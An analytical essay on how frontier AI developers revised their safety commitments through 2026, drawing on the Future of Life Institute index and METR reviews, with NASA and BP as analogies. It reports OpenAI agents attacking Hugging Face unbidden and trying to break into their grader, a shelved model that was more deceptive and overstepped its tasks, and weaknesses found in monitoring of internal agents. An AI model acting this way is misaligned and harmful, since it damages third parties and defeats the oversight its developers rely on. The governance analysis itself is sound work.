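In the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI said it would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. Under the second version, from April 2025, OpenAI rates what a model can do and then judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. The newer approach may be more sensible, since a model with a dangerous ability can be safe if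 its safeguards are good, but it leaves more to the company's judgment.

The most controversial addition lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists three conditions: OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, the overall risk of severe harm must not increase, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

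These conditions are stricter than they might seem, and the public notice is especially useful. But "more protective than the other developer's" is a low standard if that developer has almost no safeguards. OpenAI itself would also judge whether its change increased the overall risk.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether safeguards are good enough. The company's leaders can reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board can overrule the leaders. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of its flagship model finished only "after some period of broad internal use." Testing that finishes that late can't protect against what the model might do inside the company before then.

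### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The institute's evidence sheets allow a comparison of the five developers' frameworks as they stood in June 2026.

| Developer | Version | Who decides on a release | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April 2026 | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy | Yearly, on procedures |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Company leaders; a board committee can reverse them | Of security measures |
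| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | An unnamed "governance function" | None described |
| Meta | April 2026 | The Chief AI Officer | None described |
| xAI | August 2025 | Not stated | None described |

Google DeepMind has broadened its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and some risky internal uses. The framework has become vaguer about who can approve the company's response to a dangerous model, whereas an earlier version named councils that could do so. The institute also says that Google DeepMind has effectively voided earlier commitments to pause. The original version from May 2024 was not very firm, though, because Google DeepMind said that if safeguards were not ready, it would put development or deployment on hold *or* take additional measures.

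In its first framework, from 2025, Meta committed more clearly to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" level if it could not reduce the risk. The institute's reviewers judged that Meta had since backed away from that commitment. But Meta also added rules on losing control of AI systems, described its tests in more detail and promised to protect employees who report violations. It still does not disclose its thresholds for chemical and biological risks.

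xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had less to weaken. It is the only one of the five to set numerical limits for both chemical and biological misuse and loss of control, which sounds strict, but it ties no particular safeguards to them. It also says the expected benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. A company can keep commitments like these without doing very much.

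Google DeepMind and Meta published the current versions of their safety commitments within eight weeks of Anthropic's February rewrite. Williams and Freund had worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The timing fits this worry but does not confirm it, because OpenAI had adopted its competitor clause ten months before the rewrite and Google DeepMind had weakened its commitments over several versions.

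### The July 2026 study

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. It covered nine companies: the five above, Mistral from France, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China. The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators until June 3, mostly from public documents, and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five of the nine completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

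The study found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. Reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." They also found that the same four companies had dropped bans on military use of their models.

Anthropic still came first with a C+, the same grade as in the winter 2025 edition. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, Google DeepMind stayed at C, Meta rose from D to D+, and xAI fell from D to F. Despite the criticism, Anthropic's B− for safety frameworks was the highest grade in that area. The grades measure a company's current practices, so they are a poor guide to whether it kept its earlier promises.

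The finding about pause pledges is expert opinion. The institute's method does not include comparing old and new texts and coding each clause as stronger or weaker by a fixed rule. Reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked, and not all of them graded every area. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report about themselves.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained that the approach penalizes companies whose models anyone can download and adapt. Neither point much affects the main finding, because Anthropic's own documents confirm its change and OpenAI's clause is public. The claims about Google DeepMind and Meta depend more on how the reviewers interpreted the texts.

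### Calls to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development. The institute pointed out that these proposals required companies in several countries, including China, to stop together under terms everyone could verify. Neither company said what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

The statements of September 12 went further. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that morning arguing that companies must pace the development of frontier models. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

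Delaying a share sale is expensive, so it is better evidence of a change than a post agreeing with a rival. But the companies had not agreed on what "slow" meant. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their statements were an attempt to shape regulation in their favor.

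Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), the talks grew out of a July essay in which Hassabis proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves.

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking other systems, accept independent assessments, and have an independent board committee review progress. The White House announced no way to enforce these promises.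 President Trump called the commitment "morally binding," and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it "a start."

The agreement followed something like an accident. A lawsuit accused OpenAI over a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in which an AI acted autonomously rather than simply as a tool for hackers. The New York Times reported that, months earlier, OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security. The September promises therefore resemble the reforms that NASA and BP made right after their disasters. It is too early to know how the promises will hold up once attention moves elsewhere.

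### A shelved model and a proposed limit

OpenAI gave the clearest sign that a safety standard could stop a product when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

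OpenAI canceled a planned release for safety reasons, though it relied on its own standard and tests. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the interruption was short. One good decision shows that a company will act on a danger it recognizes, but not how well it recognizes dangers. NASA, for example, grounded its shuttles over cracked fuel lines but kept flying them despite falling foam.

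On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit and the limits would change over time.

OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text (lower is better). If a model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the words that actually come next, its perplexity is the inverse of their geometric mean, (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). For example, a model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8.

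Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Its co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks and can make it much more capable without making it better at predicting text.

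Kaplan's objection is strong, as Transocean's severity score showed. But he objected to how a limit would be measured, not to having one, and a public debate between two competitors about how to measure it is more than the June proposals achieved.

### Sorting the changes

A change is a weakening if the company now promises less, and a strengthening if it promises or does more. Non-delivery means the company left a promise in place but did not carry it out. A reasoned revision replaces a rule that worked badly without clearly reducing protection.

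| Change | Category | What people can dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general testing rules, 2024 | Reasoned revision | They are harder for outsiders to check |
| Anthropic's exemption for insiders, 2025 | Weakening | Anthropic says insiders add little risk |
| Anthropic's pause commitment, 2026 | Weakening | How firm it was, and whether the additions make up for it |
| Anthropic's risk reports, 2026 | Strengthening | Anthropic still writes them and mostly judges itself |
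| OpenAI's computing pledge, 2023 | Non-delivery | The evidence comes largely from unnamed sources |
| OpenAI's competitor clause, 2025 | Weakening | Its conditions limit how OpenAI can use it |
| Google DeepMind's and Meta's pause language | Weakening | Google DeepMind's original left it another option |
| Meta's rules on loss of control, 2026 | Strengthening | Nobody outside Meta has to check them |
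| The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Strengthening | It was a single decision under OpenAI's own standard |
| The Joint Commitment, 2026 | Strengthening | Nobody can enforce it |

The table excludes the September statements and the proposed capability limits because neither has yet changed any company's commitments.

Anthropic's change to its pause commitment is the hardest case to judge. Anthropic would call it a reasoned revision, and its reasons deserve to be taken seriously, but the new commitment promises less than the old one. NASA's Administrator also had reasons for returning control of the shuttle to Johnson Space Center in 1996. Anthropic was much more open than NASA, since it published the old and new texts and explained the difference. But in both cases the organization that made the reform could undo it, and people who objected could do little except complain or resign.

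## Which safeguards against decay could work at AI developers

The failures at NASA and BP suggest five safeguards that could make an AI developer's safety promises harder to undo: protected funding and a separate reporting line for safety staff, a veto held outside the product organization, rules that cover every hazardous activity, measures of the main hazard, and outside reviewers who can force a change. Some version of each exists at AI developers in late 2026, but the companies can end most of these safeguards whenever they choose.

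### What the law requires

Williams and Freund point out that the companies' own frameworks became a foundation for regulation. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all draw on them. A voluntary EU code of practice describes how developers can meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
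| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Can officials order a model withdrawn? | No | No | Yes |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and not make materially false statements about it, but the law sets no safety standard of its own. A developer that ignores a promise in its framework breaks the law, but it can legally withdraw the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so it can change its better-known policy without necessarily changing its legal obligations.

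The American fines are small. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes, while it would need 11 days to take in enough to cover the largest EU fine. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and lawmakers agreed to drop the ban before the law took effect.

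### Money and a reporting line for safety staff

A safety team with its own budget can investigate a problem even when product managers would rather not fund the work. A separate reporting line keeps those managers from deciding the team's promotions. At an AI developer, much of the budget is computing power, and safety researchers need the same chips that product teams want.

The EU code comes closest to a rule on resources for safety. Companies that sign it agree to give the people who manage severe risks enough staff, money, information and computing power, but it does not say how much is enough. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the safety policy, and staff can report violations anonymously. Williams and Freund suggested that the company also commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. Checking such a commitment would be cheap and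 easy. Anthropic's policy set no such minimum when they wrote.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing how the company divides its computing power. But according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic dropped a planned outside check of the split between safety work and making models more capable, before the evaluator METR had reached a conclusion on it. Anthropic may have had a practical reason, but the split is the number outsiders would most need to notice a repeat of OpenAI's unfulfilled computing pledge.

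Even a published figure for safety's share of spending could mislead, because some safety work, such as research on making a model follow instructions, also improves the product. A company could keep the share constant while spending less and less on safety work that has no commercial use.

Safety staff whose concerns are ignored inside the company may take them outside it. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who sees a colleague skip a test would have to rely on more general laws. This is a serious gap, because the people who noticed problems at NASA and BP often worked in engineering or operations.

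### A veto outside the product organization

The person who decides whether a model is safe to release should not also be responsible for releasing it on time. This is the idea behind NASA's unused "three keys" proposal.

OpenAI has the clearest example of a safety body that can halt a release, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI confirmed this power in October 2025 in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The agreements also require directors to consider only the company's mission, not its profits, when they decide safety questions. Because OpenAI made these commitments to state officials, they are harder to drop than a policy on its website. But at the time, every director of the nonprofit except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, also sat on the company's board.

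Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works less directly. Its members, who have no financial stake in the company, elect some of its directors. The directors can replace the chief executive, but the Trust does not rule on individual models. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's terms without the trustees' consent. Williams and Freund suggested requiring the board to approve any model above a certain level of capability, which would at least give the directors a regular decision to make.

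Both bodies could keep their full powers and still become ineffective. Part-time directors learn about a model mostly from the staff who built it, so they could end up like NASA's headquarters safety office, which signed flight certificates based on other people's analysis. They need their own technical staff and access to test results before the company announces a launch date. A veto over release also doesn't stop the company from using a model internally.

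### Models used only inside the company

BP studied the risk of major accidents only on rigs it owned, which left out the Deepwater Horizon. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by applying its rules only to models it sells. Its most capable model is often unreleased, and employees may already be using it to write code and train the next model.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had built an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, one of its strongest public models at the time (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Anthropic's policy has required such reports since February. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, but the public does not see them.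 The EU's law is weaker here because its main duties begin when a company puts a model on the market.

Internal use can already cause harm outside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), attributed the Hugging Face breach to a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to break into the "grader" that scored their work. Developers use graders in testing and training, so a rule that applied only at release would probably have taken effect too late.

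Outsiders have begun to examine how AI developers use their own AI systems internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from misaligned agents working inside the companies. Later, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the way OpenAI monitors its internal agents. They found several, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified this.

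A safeguard is weaker when the developer can decide which models it covers. Anthropic, for example, decides whether an internal model is risky enough to appear in its risk reports. A developer could also call a model an experiment or an unfinished version, much as the shuttle's tank team relabeled missing certifications to avoid needing waivers. A better trigger would be a date that is hard to dispute, such as the day most employees get access to the model. METR used this date in its study of Anthropic to place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

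### Measures of the main hazard

Injury rates reassured BP because they were easy to count and kept improving. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be how often a chatbot gives an offensive answer. That rate is worth reducing, but it is little evidence of whether an agent would sabotage its successor's training.

Anthropic's proposed measures are more directly related to the main hazard. They cover the use of computing power, how much AI research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. The company estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. This estimate needs an outside check because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

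Capability tests stop being informative once models pass nearly all of them. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had reached that point by August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company still rated the risk as low, but with noticeably less confidence.

Surveys are a poor substitute. METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's first risk report, which relied partly on an employee survey. METR criticized the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. In informal polls that October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR thought the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before, so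 the choice of measure made a sixfold difference.

Developers also need to measure whether their safeguards are working. Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the coverage of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this. But a low number of detected misuse attempts would have been meaningless during the gap, and only routine testing of the classifiers would have revealed the problem.

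### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best recent test of outside review. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined test scores for unreleased models, training data, staffing and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's AI models for the work.

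Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. A rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised them. Their main public evidence was an index that combines many tests into one score.

| Analysis of the index | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
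| 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic would make almost as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

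The exact speed-up mattered because Anthropic's policy set a threshold at double the normal rate. In its public August report, the company said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

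The public sentence was literally true, but no measurement in this area is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In Anthropic's defense, the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But readers of the public report could not have known how close the company was to its own limit.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not describe herself as part of the investigation, went further and wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Five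 days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The timing suggests that the review had some influence but doesn't prove it.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. The redactions covered most of METR's best evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors speed up.

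That concern is reasonable, since publishing a recipe for faster AI could increase the danger. But a government office could read the full evidence without publishing it, much as the nuclear industry's inspectors tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about serious problems. Mowshowitz similarly suggested that Congress subpoena the company.

### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. During the assessment, one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

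The best reply to part of this criticism is that METR publicly said Anthropic's report had understated the speed-up, which a captured reviewer would probably have avoided. But METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Gyges is right about authority, because Anthropic could end the arrangement tomorrow and risk only its reputation, whereas a utility that left the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations would have to satisfy its insurer.

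The arrangement has since grown. Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR employees were working in its offices with company equipment and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic kept the right to redact some sensitive findings. Embedded reviewers see more than visitors do, but they may grow too familiar with the people they review, a risk that quality inspectors at Kennedy Space Center also faced.

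### Giving reviewers the power to compel

A reviewer can find a problem without being able to make anyone fix it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing could become a "checkbox exercise" without measurement standards, a duty to fix deficiencies and clear responsibilities.

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers over the companies that sell models in Europe. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. These powers are only a few months old, and if the Commission lacks skilled staff, it might hesitate to use them against a company that knows far more about its own model.

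OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan US House bill that would require developers to let outside evaluators work inside them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with the same requirement, along with risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. A legal requirement would remove the main weakness of METR's position, which is that the company it reviews can withdraw its invitation. But Congress would still have to decide who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and what happens when they find a violation.

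Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test models before release. It would be patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which has real power over American stockbrokers because the law requires most firms that deal with the public to join. The authority can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI body without these features would be closer to the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote oil industry standards that nearly every company could already meet.

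Elon Musk suggested instead that the main American companies and a few Chinese ones test each other's models. Rivals have the skill and a motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them. Few companies would want to show a competitor an unreleased model.

### Where the analogy fails

NASA and BP made their reforms after people had died and investigators knew how the O-rings and the refinery tower had failed. AI developers made most of their promises before any catastrophe, so changing one may mean that the company has learned something. Studies of forgetting also apply poorly to AI developers, because they have not had a disaster to forget. The Hugging Face breach is the closest equivalent to the accidents that prompted reform at NASA and BP. Amodei urged every developer to act as if it had happened to them, and those that do will have learned more from a competitor's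 failure than most coal mines did.

Competition is a more serious difference. A slow well in the Gulf did not risk handing BP's rivals control of the industry. AI developers fear that a pause could do that, so a safeguard at one company may fail unless others adopt it too. Amodei argues that competition can also help. He writes that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in it. The claim is plausible but rests on his own account, and the effect is limited to practices that candidates or customers can see.

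AI also changes faster than nuclear technology. The nuclear industry's inspectors visit each site every two years. If AI progress ran at twice its old pace, a developer would make as much progress between visits as it used to make in four years. Even specialists have trouble keeping up. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

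The last difference is that there is no agreed measure of the danger. An inspector can measure the thickness of a pipe and compare it with a standard that engineers have used for decades. No test can yet show with similar confidence that a model won't deceive its developers. The Navy has a strict rule that submarines must meet their safety requirements, but a similar rule for models is much less useful if nobody knows which requirements matter.

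These differences mostly affect technical rules. The organizational problems are the same: who pays the safety staff, who can overrule them, and which activities the rules leave out. The eleven-month classifier gap and the sentence about a "factor of 2" resemble what investigators found at NASA and BP.

### Law or revision?

Critics of self-regulation argue that voluntary promises can't survive competition. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that regulation shapes market incentives, and that a race between companies free to do as they like invites the worst outcomes. He also notes that Anthropic's chief executive proposed how to slow the race while the company was winning it and preparing to sell shares. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarizes the terms of the White House accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police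 yourselves."

Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause commitment support this position, and Williams and Freund pointed out that the same reasons also justified pushing harder for regulation. Amodei's November proposal is a step in that direction. But law does not guarantee that safeguards will last either. The offshore drilling rules have loosened and tightened with each change of president, and the RAISE Act lost its strongest provision before it took effect.

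Supporters of flexible commitments reply that strict early rules would often have been wrong. Amodei thinks it would have made little sense to slow down in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He writes that studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Williams and Freund also want safety frameworks to keep changing and warn against settling on one approach too early.

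They are right about many technical details, such as which tests to run. But companies and governments could have used extra time from 2023 on to build organizations for outside review, whatever models could do then. Anthropic said in 2026 that broader outside review was not feasible because there were no well-established organizations to do it.

A law can avoid much of this conflict by fixing who decides and leaving the technical limits open to revision. The law on Naval Reactors sets the director's term and authority but does not specify how to design a reactor. A similar law for AI could let developers tighten a safety rule at once but require an outside body's consent to loosen one. The consent requirement would matter most when a model is close to a threshold, because that is when the company has the most to gain from moving the threshold. Developers would object that an outside body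 might take months to approve a sensible change, so the law would also need to set a short deadline for decisions and give the body enough money to hire people able to make them.
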